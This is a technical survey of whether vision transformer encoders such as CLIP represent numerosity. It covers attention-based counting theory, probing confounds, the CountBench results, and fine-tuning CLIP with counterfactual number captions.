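# Do vision transformers represent how many objects are in an image?

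## How an image encoder could carry the number of objects

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that turns an image into vectors, each a list of several hundred numbers. Classifiers use these vectors instead of the pixels to label images, search engines use them to find similar pictures, and language models use them to answer questions about a scene. It is not obvious whether the vectors also contain numerosity, the number of items in a visual scene. CLIP, the best-known model with a ViT encoder, often picks a caption with the wrong number word. Its image vectors may contain no count, or they may contain one that CLIP doesn't use when it compares the image with captions. Telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of how the encoder produces the vectors.

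### From patches to one vector

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) describes how a vision transformer first cuts an image into patches that do not overlap. A learned linear map turns each patch's pixels into a vector, and the network adds another vector that marks the patch's position. The result is a patch token, which later layers update. An image 224 pixels on a side, cut into patches of 16 pixels on a side, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens. With 32-pixel patches, the same image gives only 49, and several small objects may then share a patch. The network also processes a class token alongside the patch tokens. This vector starts with the same learned value for every image, represents no particular location, and gathers information from the other tokens.

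Each layer has two steps. The first, attention, computes a score between each token and every token, including itself. The softmax function exponentiates a token's scores and divides each by their total, so the resulting weights are positive and sum to 1. The token then receives the weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, after a linear transformation. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. In the second step, a small feed-forward network (an MLP) processes each token separately. Each step adds its result to the token's vector. After the last layer, the class token serves as the summary of the image.

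Most of the difficulty with counting comes from averaging, because the average of five identical vectors is the same as the average of one.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. A linear map takes the class token into a space that the two encoders share, and the model compares an image with a caption by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of their vectors divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Training on batches of captioned images raises the similarity of each matching pair and lowers that of every mismatched pair. CLIP can then classify images without further training. A user writes one caption per class ("An image of a Chihuahua"), and the prediction is the caption with the highest similarity. Zero-shot counting works the same way, with captions that differ only in the number word. Because cosine similarity depends only on the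 angle between the vectors, a count that changed only the length of the image vector would not affect the prediction.

Researchers who want to know what a vector contains usually train a probe. They freeze the network, collect its vectors for many images with known counts, and fit a small classifier or regressor, most often a linear one, to predict the count. For example, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted linear classifiers at each layer in *Numerosity VLM*, on the class token where there was one and on the mean of the patch tokens. If the probe works on new images, the vectors contain information about the count that a probe of that type can extract. This doesn't show how the information got there or whether anything downstream uses it.

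### Four claims that need different evidence

People who write that a model "represents number" can mean any of four things.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The encoder individuates objects: it registers each one as a separate thing | A test on pairs of patches (same object or different objects?) that still works when two identical objects touch |
| The count is decodable | A probe that predicts the count on new images, and does so better than a probe on an untrained network or a probe that sees only covered area |
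| The encoder has a count feature: a unit, latent or direction whose value follows the number of objects | Images in which object type, size, area and layout vary separately from number, with the feature following number throughout |
| The model uses the count | An intervention: change the feature and nothing else, and the model's answer changes to match |

One of these claims can be true while another is false. An encoder can represent five dogs separately in its patch tokens without having any vector that represents "five". A probe can read a count from an encoder that doesn't represent objects separately, as the example below shows, and probes have done this even on untrained networks for images of large discs. The patch tokens might also contain a count feature that never reaches the class token, in which case CLIP's choice of caption could not depend on it. The claim that the model uses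 the count is the hardest to establish, because an intervention that changes the count usually changes something else as well.

### A worked example

This example and its arithmetic are invented. An image has 196 patches and n objects, each filling exactly one patch. Suppose every background patch has the vector b, and some early layer adds a fixed vector v to every patch with an object on it, with no other changes to the patch vectors.

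The mean over patches is b + (n/196)v, so each additional object moves it the same distance along v. A linear probe that measures the distance along v and multiplies by the right constant returns exactly n. The network itself has not counted the objects, because it only marked patches as "object here" and the researcher added them up by taking the mean. If three objects fill four patches each, the mean becomes b + (12/196)v, the same as for twelve objects that fill one patch each, and the probe returns 12. The probe measures how many patches the objects cover, which can't be distinguished from the number of objects when every object is the same size.

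The class token, by contrast, can give patches unequal weights. Suppose it gives each object patch 50 times the weight of a background patch, ignoring for now the weight it gives itself. The share of its attention on objects is then 50n / (196 + 49n), and it receives b plus that share of v.

| Objects | Plain mean: share on objects | Class token, 50 to 1 | Class token, no weight on background |
|---|---|---|---|
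| 1 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.046 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.051 | 0.73 | 1 |

The first object changes the share by 0.20 and the tenth by about 0.02. With exact arithmetic, one can still solve for the count, n. In practice, the vectors also vary with lighting, pose and everything else in the scene. An error of 0.01 in the share shifts the estimated count by about 0.06 of an object when there is one object, and by about half an object when there are ten. Nine objects also give exactly the same share as ten if one of the nine extends into a second patch.

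When the class token puts no weight on the background, it receives b + v however many objects there are, so the count is lost. A class token that is very good at finding the dogs, which is what most captions reward, is therefore poor at passing on how many there are. At a weighting of 5 to 1 for objects over background, it would take about 33 objects to draw half the attention, and the code would be close to linear over the first ten. At 50 to 1, it would take only four.

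### What softmax attention can and cannot count

A sharp average loses the count, as Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett pointed out in *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering* (2018). They compared an image of one cat with an image made of two copies of it side by side. Softmax gives the single cat a weight of 1 and each of the two cats a weight of 0.5, so the averaged vectors are identical. They argued that further rounds of attention do not help, because one cat's score does not depend on whether another is present. They instead computed the count from the attention weights, before any averaging. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) makes the more general point that a mean can separate two collections only if the proportions of their elements differ.

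Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, extended this result to a whole stack of layers. They proved that a transformer with neither positional encodings nor a causal mask (the rule that a token may attend only to earlier ones) preserves the ratio of zeros to ones in a sequence but not how many there are of each. The sequences 10 and 1100 therefore get the same representation at every layer. This limit does not carry over to images, because a ViT has positional encodings and a fixed number of patches. With 196 patches, five object patches give a ratio of 5 to 191, and no other number of object patches gives that ratio.

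A transformer can also count when the input length varies, provided one token occurs exactly once. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers can express every property built by combining polynomial inequalities in the token counts with "and", "or" and "not", such as "more a's than b's". The proof needs neither positional encodings nor masking. It does not contradict Barbero and colleagues, because the input always ends in a single end marker, and the ratio of a token's frequency to the marker's frequency equals that token's count. The class token of a ViT also occurs once and attends to itself. The last column of the table above therefore understates what a real encoder can do, because if the class token keeps some weight for itself, the share that goes to the objects still rises with n. The theorem shows which functions suitable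 weights could compute, but it gives no reason to expect that training on captions finds those weights.

What such a code costs to read is the subject of Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*. They analysed one attention head in one layer, with no MLP and no positional encoding, on sequences of spaces and letters that end in a boundary token. The task is to report the number of spaces, n, from the boundary token's vector, for sequences up to a maximum length L. If the input holds only spaces, that vector lies on a straight segment at position n/(n + γ), where γ is the weight of the boundary token relative to one space. The 50-to-1 example above has the same form, with γ = 4 and a constant factor of 50/49. Their main results are these:

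- If attention weights do not have to sum to 1, a linear read-out gives the exact count, with parameters that need not grow with L.
- With softmax, a linear read-out is never exact at finite parameter values. It can be right after rounding to the nearest integer, but only if the vectors in the model are allowed to grow. The required length of the largest one grows in proportion to L without normalization.
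- Layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size, changes that rate. Applied after attention with a learned scaling, it lowers the growth to L^(3/4); without the learned scaling the growth is L^(3/2). Applied before attention without learned scaling, it caps the range at a length of order e^√d for vectors of d numbers, however large the parameters.
- A classifier with a separate output for each possible count escapes both the growth and the cap. Compression pushes the counts together but leaves them in order, and a classifier needs only the order.

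The classifier has a different drawback, which is that the gap between the right answer and the runner-up shrinks as the maximum length grows. In the models that Shaffy and colleagues trained, the smallest gap fell from about 10^-3 at a maximum length of 100 to 10^-6 at 1,000.

Their bound on the error of a linear read-out also applies to the worked example. For γ = 4 and counts from 0 to 10, the bound is 1.5. The best linear regressor predicts 4.5 for three objects and 8.5 for ten, although the vectors determine the count completely. A classifier trained on the same vectors could get every count right if there were little noise. Two probing experiments on the same encoder can therefore disagree just because one used a regressor and the other a classifier.

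*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) adds a limit that depends on the number of kinds of token. If the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are kinds, each kind can have its own direction, and a single layer with equal attention weights can count any of them perfectly. This is the plain mean of the worked example, with one v per kind. If there are at least twice as many kinds as dimensions, the directions overlap, and for any choice of vectors this method has an error of at least order √n on some sequence of length n. Counting is still possible if the token attends only to its own kind, so that each of c matches gets a weight near 1/c, and an MLP turns 1/c back into c. However, the MLP's width has to grow in proportion to the sequence length. The result applies only loosely to images, because image patches do not come from a fixed vocabulary.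 It does suggest that if CLIP had a separate direction for the count of every kind of object it can name, those directions would overlap in a space of several hundred dimensions.

Results from two trained systems support the general picture. In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023), Ouellette, Pfister and Jud gave a standard transformer encoder a counting task on small grids of digits. It failed to learn a general solution, which they attributed to attention weights having to sum to 1. A variant without softmax and layer normalization scored 100% on all their tests. In *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention* (2024), Krimmel, Achterhold and Stueckler studied a module that divides an image's features among a small set of vectors called slots, ideally one per object. The original module gives each slot a weighted mean of its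 features. They proved that no single formula can recover from that mean what fraction of the image went to the slot. A weighted sum preserves the fraction for almost all parameter settings, and switching to it improved segmentation of scenes with more objects than the training images had. But the fraction is again an area, so a slot that holds a quarter of the image may contain one large object or many small ones.

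None of these proofs rules out a vision transformer that counts to ten. With 196 tokens the growth rates are mild, and e^√d is around 10^12 for vectors of d = 768 numbers, a common width. The theory does predict that a count passing through softmax attention tends to be compressed, with small numbers well apart and larger ones close together.

### Area, item size and other stand-ins for number

The problem with the three large objects is general, because more objects of a given size cover more of the image. A probe that seems to decode number may therefore be decoding covered area. No single set of images removes this area confound, because the total area of the items equals their number times the area of one item. If the experimenter keeps item size fixed, total area rises in proportion to number. Keeping total area fixed means the items must shrink as their number grows, so the number can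 be worked out from the size of any one item.

Fu and colleagues built their test images around this identity. In their baseline condition, every item measures 50 by 50 pixels, so 100 items cover a hundred times the area of one. In another condition, the total area stays at 250,000 square pixels, so a single item is 500 pixels on a side and each of 100 items is 50. On the constant-area images alone, a probe could do well by estimating the size of the shapes. It could also use the total length of their outlines, because visual networks respond readily to edges. For square items of constant total area, that length grows with the square root of the number of items, increasing tenfold from 1 item to 100.

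The number of items in an image equals the area of their convex hull times the density of items inside it. The convex hull is the outline a rubber band would make around all the items. When items are scattered at random over a canvas, adding more tends to enlarge the hull. In a third condition, Fu and colleagues held the hull's perimeter roughly fixed, so density rose with number.

Combining conditions avoids this problem. If the probe in the worked example is trained on objects of one patch each, it will output twelve for every image in which the objects cover twelve patches in total. A probe that had learned item size would instead fail on images where item size never changes. A signal can plausibly be said to represent number only if the same read-out gives the right number in both sets of images. The read-out should also stay accurate when density and convex hull change.

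Written digits can also stand in for the number of objects, which matters for CLIP in particular because its training ties images to words. A photograph of six people and a photograph of a door with a 6 on it can both lie close to the word "six" in CLIP's embedding space. A unit that responds to both alike may represent the word or the symbol rather than how many things the scene contains. Images of dots and plain shapes on an empty background avoid this problem, but CLIP's training data contained few images like them.

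## CLIP's failure to match number words to images, and fine-tuning against it

Researchers have known since CLIP's release that it handles number words badly. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), by Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues, was the first detailed attempt to explain and fix this. They tested CLIP and BASIC, a similar contrastive model from Google, and then fine-tuned both to match images with the right number word. The fine-tuning worked well, but it doesn't show whether the original image vectors lacked a count or contained one that the caption vectors did not match.

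### Retrieval and CountBench

Paiss and colleagues first tested CLIP with image search. They took images from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, and grouped them by a word in the caption, such as "dogs" or "cars". They then searched each group with captions like "a photo of six dogs", for every number from two to ten. For numbers above three, the top results often showed arbitrary numbers of objects, and the same image often came back for several different numbers. Sometimes an image matched the number only in its printed text. A search for "nine hearts", for example, returned an image with eleven hearts and a printed 9. The same confusion of digits with object number appears in one of CLIP's attention heads. The images weren't labelled with true counts, so Paiss and colleagues compared the results by eye.

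CountBench measures how well a model matches number words to images. It contains 540 images from LAION-400M, 60 for each number from two to ten. Each image comes with its original caption and eight copies in which the number word is replaced with one of the other numbers. The model chooses among the nine captions zero-shot, so random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time.

CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder, which has only 49 patch tokens, scored 31.67%. Its mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the predicted and true count, was 1.53. BASIC-S scored 17.97% with an MAE of 2.13, barely better than the 2.22 from answering "six" for every image. Saying that CLIP can't count is a little too strong, because its answers did follow the number of objects to some extent. The larger CLIP ViT-L/14 did reasonably well from two to four but failed on larger numbers.

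CountBench also has weaknesses as a test of numerosity. Its images are ordinary web images, so nothing keeps covered area or item size constant. According to the preprint of *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, the images with higher counts are more often flat collections of items than real scenes, so the style of a picture is a clue to its number. Some captions also let a model find the number without using the image. For example, one image shows the seven moai at Ahu Akivi, and a model trained on enough captions about that site could pick "seven" without counting the statues.

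### Why captions teach so little about number

Paiss and colleagues proposed three reasons for the failure. The first is that captions rarely state numbers above about five, and people mostly write "a group of" or "many" instead. Most people can tell the number of objects at a glance only up to about four (psychologists call this subitizing), and captioners seldom count larger groups. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) add in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that captioners usually have no reason to count, because "six cats" tells most readers little more than "a group of cats".

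The second reason is that a number in a caption is often an age, a time, an address or a model number, as in "iPhone 5", rather than a count. Kamath and colleagues estimated how often captions give real counts in LAION-2B, a larger collection from the same project. Number words occur in 8.8% of its captions. They checked 100 of those captions by hand and estimated that only 1.7% of all captions state a number of objects that is visible in the image. On that estimate, a model would learn either nothing or something false about counting from about four in five captions with number words.

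Even so, 1.7% of two billion captions is more than 30 million. *CountVideoBench* (2026) repeats the view that image-text training supplies "essentially no supervision for cardinality", which seems wrong for small numbers but much closer to the truth for large ones. When Paiss and colleagues searched LAION-400M for captions whose number word matched the count of visible objects, they found over 158,000 for "two" and only around 100 for "ten".

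The third reason is the training objective, which would be a problem even if every caption gave an accurate count. CLIP only has to pick out an image's own caption from the others in the batch. Suppose a batch has four captions: "three dogs on a beach", "a red sports car", "a wedding cake" and "sunset over the Alps". The word "dogs" is enough to match the first caption to its photograph, so an image encoder that didn't represent the number of objects would do as well on this batch as one that did.

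The size of the effect follows from the loss, which divides each similarity by a temperature τ and applies a softmax over the batch. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* that the gradient from a wrong caption is at most (1/τ)e^(−Δ/τ), where Δ is how far its similarity to the image falls below that of the right caption. If the dog photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with each of the others, then at τ = 0.01, the value Wang and colleagues used for fine-tuning, each wrong caption gets a softmax weight of about e^(−10), or 0.00005. If "five dogs on a beach" is added to the batch with a similarity of 0.295, its weight is 0.38, and its gradient is about 13,000 times as large as that of the sports car caption.

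In a real batch of tens of thousands of captions, those that mention different numbers of dogs usually also differ in breed, setting and wording, and any of these differences can be enough to match a caption to its image. Training therefore rewards attention to number only occasionally, and mostly for the small numbers that people write down. Kamath and colleagues found a similar effect with "not". When contrastive models had to choose a caption such as "a photo of a dog that is not brown", most scored about 12%, where guessing would give 25%. The models seemed to ignore "not" and choose a caption naming an attribute that the object did have.

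### Fine-tuning with a swapped number

Paiss and colleagues tried a fix that addresses all three reasons. They first kept only captions with a spelled-out number from "two" to "ten", because digits and higher numbers were mostly dates, times or addresses. They then ran an object detector on each image and kept the image only if the count of the most frequently detected type of object equalled the number in the caption. For example, a photograph captioned "three dogs" stays if the detector finds exactly three dogs and no more than three of any other type of object.

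The remaining examples were very unevenly distributed, with about a thousand times as many for "two" as for "ten". A model could lower its loss on such data by giving common number words higher scores regardless of the image. Paiss and colleagues therefore limited each number from two to six to about 37,000 examples. For seven and above, they used all the examples they had, which was about 7,000 for "seven" and 1,500 for "ten".

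During training, each caption in this set gets a counterfactual twin with a different, randomly chosen number, so that "five dogs" might become "eight dogs". Write i for the image vector, t for the vector of the true caption and t′ for that of the twin. The counting loss over N such examples is

L_count = −(1/N) Σ log [ exp(i·t) / (exp(i·t) + exp(i·t′)) ]

and the total loss is L = L_CLIP + λL_count, where L_CLIP is the ordinary contrastive loss on the whole batch and λ sets the weight of the counting part. For one example, the counting loss equals log(1 + exp(i·t′ − i·t)), so it depends only on the difference between the two similarities. The captions share every word except the number, so the noun no longer helps. Reducing the loss moves the image vector in the direction t − t′. It also moves the true caption's vector towards the image and the twin's away from it. Both encoders receive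 a gradient, and Paiss and colleagues mention no frozen weights in either.

They trained for 20,000 steps with batches of 32,768 pairs, of which 1 in 32 came from the counting set. That set had roughly 200,000 examples, so each one was used about a hundred times. The comparison below, on CountBench, separates the effect of the data from the effect of the loss.

| Training | CLIP-B/32 accuracy | CLIP-B/32 MAE | BASIC-S accuracy | BASIC-S MAE |
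|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.67% | 1.53 | 17.97% | 2.13 |
| Fine-tuned on general web data | 32.94% | 1.44 | 22.75% | 2.02 |
| Plus the filtered counting set, ordinary loss only | 44.26% | 0.97 | 30.59% | 1.29 |
| Plus the counting loss, on any caption with a number word | 49.81% | 1.28 | 28.68% | 1.87 |
| Plus the counting loss, on the filtered set | 75.93% | 0.49 | 69.02% | 0.64 |

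Accurate captions alone added 11 points to CLIP's score over general fine-tuning, and the counting loss on unfiltered captions added 17. Together they added 43, well over the sum. This fits the explanation that CLIP's failure comes from both its captions and its training objective, because a loss that makes the model attend to the number word is of limited use when most number words are wrong. Raising the counting share of the batch to a quarter lowered accuracy to 69.81%, and raising λ, the weight of the counting loss, from 1 to 10 lowered it to 72.59%, which Paiss and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the small counting set.

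Performance on most other tasks hardly changed. Accuracy on ImageNet, the standard object-recognition benchmark, was 64.97% after general fine-tuning alone and 64.06% after the counting treatment. Accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, fell more, from 41.66% to 37.69%.

The tuned model still did worse on some of the higher numbers. Paiss and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training examples, which is plausible because there were 37,000 examples for "six" and only 1,500 for "ten". But softmax attention compresses larger counts, which would produce the same drop. Only training with equal numbers of examples for each number word could separate the two causes. Paiss and colleagues did not test numbers above ten.

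### A replication at small scale

In *[Re] Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2024), Mestha, Agrawal and colleagues tried to reproduce the result with far less computing power, and released their code as CountCLIP. They searched two million LAION images and found about 2,000 usable counting examples, a hundredth of the number in the original study. Each batch held five image-text pairs, one of them from the counting set. At least 30 of the 540 CountBench images were no longer online, and Paiss and colleagues told them that company policy prevented sharing the files.

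Before fine-tuning, CLIP-B/32 scored 27.5% on a copy of the benchmark. Fine-tuning it with the original counting loss and a learning-rate schedule like the original one lowered its accuracy, which never rose above 25.93% and ended at 22.59%.

Mestha and colleagues then changed the method to compare each true caption with captions containing all eight wrong numbers instead of one, and to give rare numbers more weight in the loss. The best version's score peaked at 28.88% and fell to 26.33% by the end of training. They present the peak as a 1.38-point improvement over the baseline, but that difference is about seven images, and the standard error on a benchmark this size is about two points.

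The replication is weak evidence against the original result. The numbers from seven to ten had fewer than 20 training examples each, and the tuned models rarely predicted them. With five captions per batch, the ordinary contrastive loss also compares each image with very few captions, which may have damaged what CLIP had already learned. Still, the replication suggests that the counting loss is not an easy fix, and that a few thousand examples are not enough, at least with this training setup, to make CLIP use a count it might already represent.

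### Scores of later contrastive models

In 2026, Kamath and colleagues repeated the CountBench test on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION. They used the 507 images that were still available and cut each caption down to a number and an object ("3 light bulbs") so that a model could not use the rest of the wording.

| OpenCLIP encoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 43.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.1% |
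| ViT-L/14 | 64.1% |
| ViT-g/14 | 59.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | 60.0% |

These scores are much better than the 31.67% of 2023, but the captions and training data are different. CountBench images come from LAION, so the OpenCLIP models may have been trained on many of them with captions that stated the number. The two largest encoders did no better than ViT-L/14. Across 32 models of different sizes and amounts of training data, accuracy did rise with computing power, but so slowly that, by Kamath and colleagues' curve, reaching human performance would take several more orders of magnitude of computing power.

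Vision-language models (VLMs), which feed an image encoder's output to a language model that answers in text, now do far better than contrastive models on the same images. In *Counting Circuits* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B answered 87.98% of the CountBench questions correctly before any extra training. The older LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses CLIP as its image encoder, answered 42.16% correctly. VLMs differ from contrastive models in many ways, so this gap is weak evidence about the image vectors.

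The OpenCLIP models are also several years old, so their scores are weak evidence about contrastive encoders released in 2025 and 2026. SigLIP, a more recent design than CLIP that Google trained with a different contrastive loss, has been tested on MMVP-VLM, a small benchmark that includes 15 pairs of images for quantity. A model gets credit for a pair only if it matches both images to the right captions, so independent guessing would get 25%. The pairs were chosen because the original CLIP gives both images nearly the same vector, so CLIP is bound to do badly. Wang and colleagues measured 13.33% (two pairs) for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 40% (six pairs) for SigLIP.

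### Which encoder learned to count?

CLIP's image encoder may have represented the number of objects even before fine-tuning raised accuracy from 32% to 76%. CLIP chooses between "three dogs" and "five dogs" by which caption vector has the larger dot product with the image vector. When the vectors have equal length, the choice depends only on the sign of i·(t_three − t_five), where i is the image vector and t_three and t_five are the caption vectors. The choice goes wrong if the image vector is the same for three dogs and five, or if it changes with the number of dogs in a direction perpendicular to the difference between the caption vectors. Fine-tuning both encoders could fix either problem.

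Some evidence suggests that the text encoder was part of the problem. Paiss and colleagues trained two versions of Imagen, a model that generates images from text, one on text vectors from the original CLIP and one on text vectors from the tuned CLIP. On prompts that ask for a specific number of objects, the first was right 24.12% of the time and the second 40.35%. Imagen does not use CLIP's image encoder, so changes to that encoder can't explain the gain. The counting training set may have contributed, however, because Paiss and colleagues also say that their image generator used it.

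*Can CLIP Count Stars?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the text and image encoders of nine CLIP models separately. Among the number words tested, "zero" was the most similar to both "fewer" and "more", so the text vectors don't lie along a simple scale from less to more. But the text encoder does seem to represent differences between quantities. *Individuation in Neural Models with and without Visual Grounding* (2024) compared CLIP's text encoder with two text-only models and found it closer to the human pattern, in which one apple and two apples differ more than nine apples and ten apples.

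Zhang, Liu and colleagues generated pictures with different numbers of circles and found that CLIP's image vectors for them lay close together. They concluded that CLIP does not understand quantity in images. However, vectors that are close together can still encode a count. In the invented example with 196 patches, each extra object moved the mean vector by only 1/196 of v, yet a probe could read the number exactly. The circle result shows that the number of objects has little influence on overall similarity, which is a good reason to expect poor zero-shot counting.

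Tuning only the text encoder would show more clearly whether CLIP's image encoder already represents number. If the image encoder stays frozen, any improvement must come from information that was already in the image vectors. The embeddings of the tuned number captions would then work much like the weights of a linear probe. LiT uses this arrangement for general image-text training, but neither Paiss and colleagues nor Mestha and colleagues tried it for counting.

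The one-sided experiments closest to this question froze the text encoder instead. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un²CLIP*, tuned the image encoder so that an image generator could reconstruct pictures more faithfully from its vectors. Wang and colleagues tuned it with captions, while keeping its vectors close to the original ones and copying similarities between images from DINOv2, a model trained without text. Neither used count labels. Their results on the 15 quantity pairs of MMVP-VLM were these:

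| Image encoder | Study | Pairs right before | Pairs right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | Li and colleagues | 3 | 4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | Li and colleagues | 3 | 2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Li and colleagues | 4 | 3 |
| SigLIP | Li and colleagues | 5 | 7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | Wang and colleagues | 2 | 2 |
| SigLIP | Wang and colleagues | 6 | 6 |

The changes go in both directions, and none is larger than two pairs. The two studies' scores for the same untuned CLIP model differ by one pair, and Wang and colleagues explicitly decline to draw conclusions from single categories. A clear gain would have shown that the existing number captions are usable, but not whether the original image vectors represent the number of objects, because fine-tuning changes those vectors.

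*Open-world Text-specified Object Counting* (2023) also froze CLIP's text encoder and tuned the image encoder, this time with counting data. The resulting system, CounTX, counts well enough to be useful, but it does not choose between number words. The text names only the kind of object, and an added decoder produces a density map, an image whose pixel values sum to the count. Its success is therefore weak evidence about CLIP's class token. A probe on the frozen encoder is the best test of the original image vectors.

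## Reading counts out of a frozen CLIP encoder

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues tested the model on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain background. They read counts from the frozen image encoder in two ways. The first was zero-shot counting, in which CLIP chose among eight numbers. The second was a logistic regression classifier, fitted to the image vectors of 2,000 labelled scenes and tested on 500 others. If the eight counts are equally common, guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

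With the ViT-B/16 encoder, zero-shot accuracy was 23.4% and probe accuracy was 57.1%. With the larger ViT-L/14, they were 24.3% and 57.8%. The standard error on 500 images is about two points, so there is no clear difference between the two encoders.

### What the gap between the two readouts means

Both readouts are linear classifiers on h, the class token after the last layer. The probe scores each count k as w_k·h + b_k and predicts the count with the highest score. Zero-shot CLIP ranks the captions by t_k·(Wh), where t_k is the vector of the caption for count k, scaled to length 1, and W is the linear map into the space shared with text. This equals (Wᵀt_k)·h, so each caption provides a set of probe weights that were not fitted to CLEVR. For this reason, Radford and colleagues treat the accuracy of a well-fitted probe as a rough upper limit on zero-shot accuracy.

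The class token therefore contains information related to the number of CLEVR objects that comparison with the number captions does not recover. The caption vectors may point in the wrong directions, or W may remove the information. In ViT-B/16, W turns 768 numbers into 512, so at least 256 independent directions in the class token have no effect on any caption's score. Radford and colleagues fitted their probe to the vector before W, so their result is compatible with either explanation.

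A low zero-shot score is also a poor guide to how much a probe can extract. Some CLIP encoders are convolutional, an older design that slides small filters over the image. One of these, RN101, scored 28.1% zero-shot and 50.3% with a probe. The much larger RN50x16 scored lower zero-shot, at 17.6%, but higher with a probe, at 53.8%.

However, the gap between zero-shot and probe accuracy can also be large on tasks other than counting. On EuroSAT's satellite images, ViT-L/14 scored 59.9% zero-shot and 98.2% with a probe. A probe learns from labelled examples what the images in a particular dataset look like, whereas the captions used for zero-shot classification have to work for any image.

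It is also unclear whether the CLEVR probe detects number or a correlated cue, such as the objects' total area or the total length of their outlines. CLEVR objects come in two sizes, with large ones twice as wide as small ones. Suppose that all eight counts and both sizes are equally likely, and that the objects have the same shape, are equally far from the camera and do not overlap. A large object then covers four times the area of a small one. The best possible classifier would get the count right about 80% of the time from the exact total area alone, and about half the time from the exact total outline length alone. The two measurements together would determine the count exactly. Overlap and differences in shape and distance make these cues less reliable in real CLEVR scenes, but the probe's score of 57% is not high enough to rule them out.

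Accuracy also doesn't measure how large the errors are. If the probe's errors were bell-shaped with the same spread at every count, 57% accuracy would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.7 objects, and more than 95% of the answers would be within one of the true count. But 57% accuracy is also compatible with errors concentrated among the scenes with eight to ten objects, as we would expect if softmax attention compresses larger counts.

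*Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) later reported much lower probe scores from the same encoders. Those scores came from CLIP-Benchmark, a public evaluation toolkit.

| Encoder | Study | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Radford and colleagues | 23.4% | 57.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Gong and colleagues | 21.21% | 23.68% |
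| ViT-L/14 | Radford and colleagues | 24.3% | 57.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | Gong and colleagues | 19.43% | 41.25% |

In the second study, the probe on ViT-B/16 hardly beat the captions. The two studies fitted their classifiers by different procedures, and possibly to different vectors. If the toolkit's probe was fitted to the vector after W, it can't use whatever W removes. A low score may also just mean that the classifier was badly fitted, so the 57.1% is the more informative of the two ViT-B/16 results. But the 33-point gap between them is a good reason not to compare probe scores across papers.

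### Encoders trained without captions

That caution matters for the most tempting comparison, with encoders that learned from images alone. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), which introduced the I-JEPA encoder, gives linear-probe accuracies on CLEVR counting for five self-supervised vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet photographs without labels.

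| Encoder | Training task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, ViT-H/14 | Reconstruct the pixels of hidden patches | 90.5% |
| I-JEPA, ViT-H/14 | Predict the vectors of hidden blocks | 86.7% |
| DINO, ViT-B/8 | Give different views of one image similar vectors | 86.6% |
| iBOT, ViT-L/16 | DINO's task plus prediction of hidden patches | 85.7% |
| data2vec, ViT-L/16 | Predict the vectors of hidden patches | 85.3% |

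These scores are about 30 points above CLIP's, but the probes behind them had several advantages. For encoders with a class token, the I-JEPA researchers tried the last layer's class token and the concatenated class tokens of the last four layers, each with and without a normalization step, and reported the best result. They probably also trained their probes on many more labelled scenes, since CLEVR's full training set has 70,000 and Radford and colleagues used 2,000. The table therefore can't show that training on captions made CLIP lose count information.

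In the published comparison, the training task makes little difference to counting among the self-supervised encoders. Their five scores lie within about five points of each other, although on a companion task, judging distance in the same scenes, DINO scored 53.4% and I-JEPA 72.4%. DINO's counting result is surprising because it trains on random crops of an image, and two crops of a crowded scene often contain different numbers of objects. Training the encoder to give those crops similar vectors should discourage it from keeping the count. This effect may be weak on ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one main object. Alternatively, the probe may use area or outlines, which an encoder may preserve for other reasons. The comparison has no untrained network as a baseline, so it can't show how much of the 85% to 90% came from training.

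Patch size may matter more than model size. DINO's encoder is by far the smallest of the five, but it divides the image into 8×8-pixel patches, giving it 784 patch tokens. When the I-JEPA researchers trained on a larger image collection, their ViT-H/14 reached 88.6%, while the bigger ViT-G/16 reached only 86.7%. They suggest that the ViT-G/16's larger patches hurt its performance on tasks that depend on local detail.

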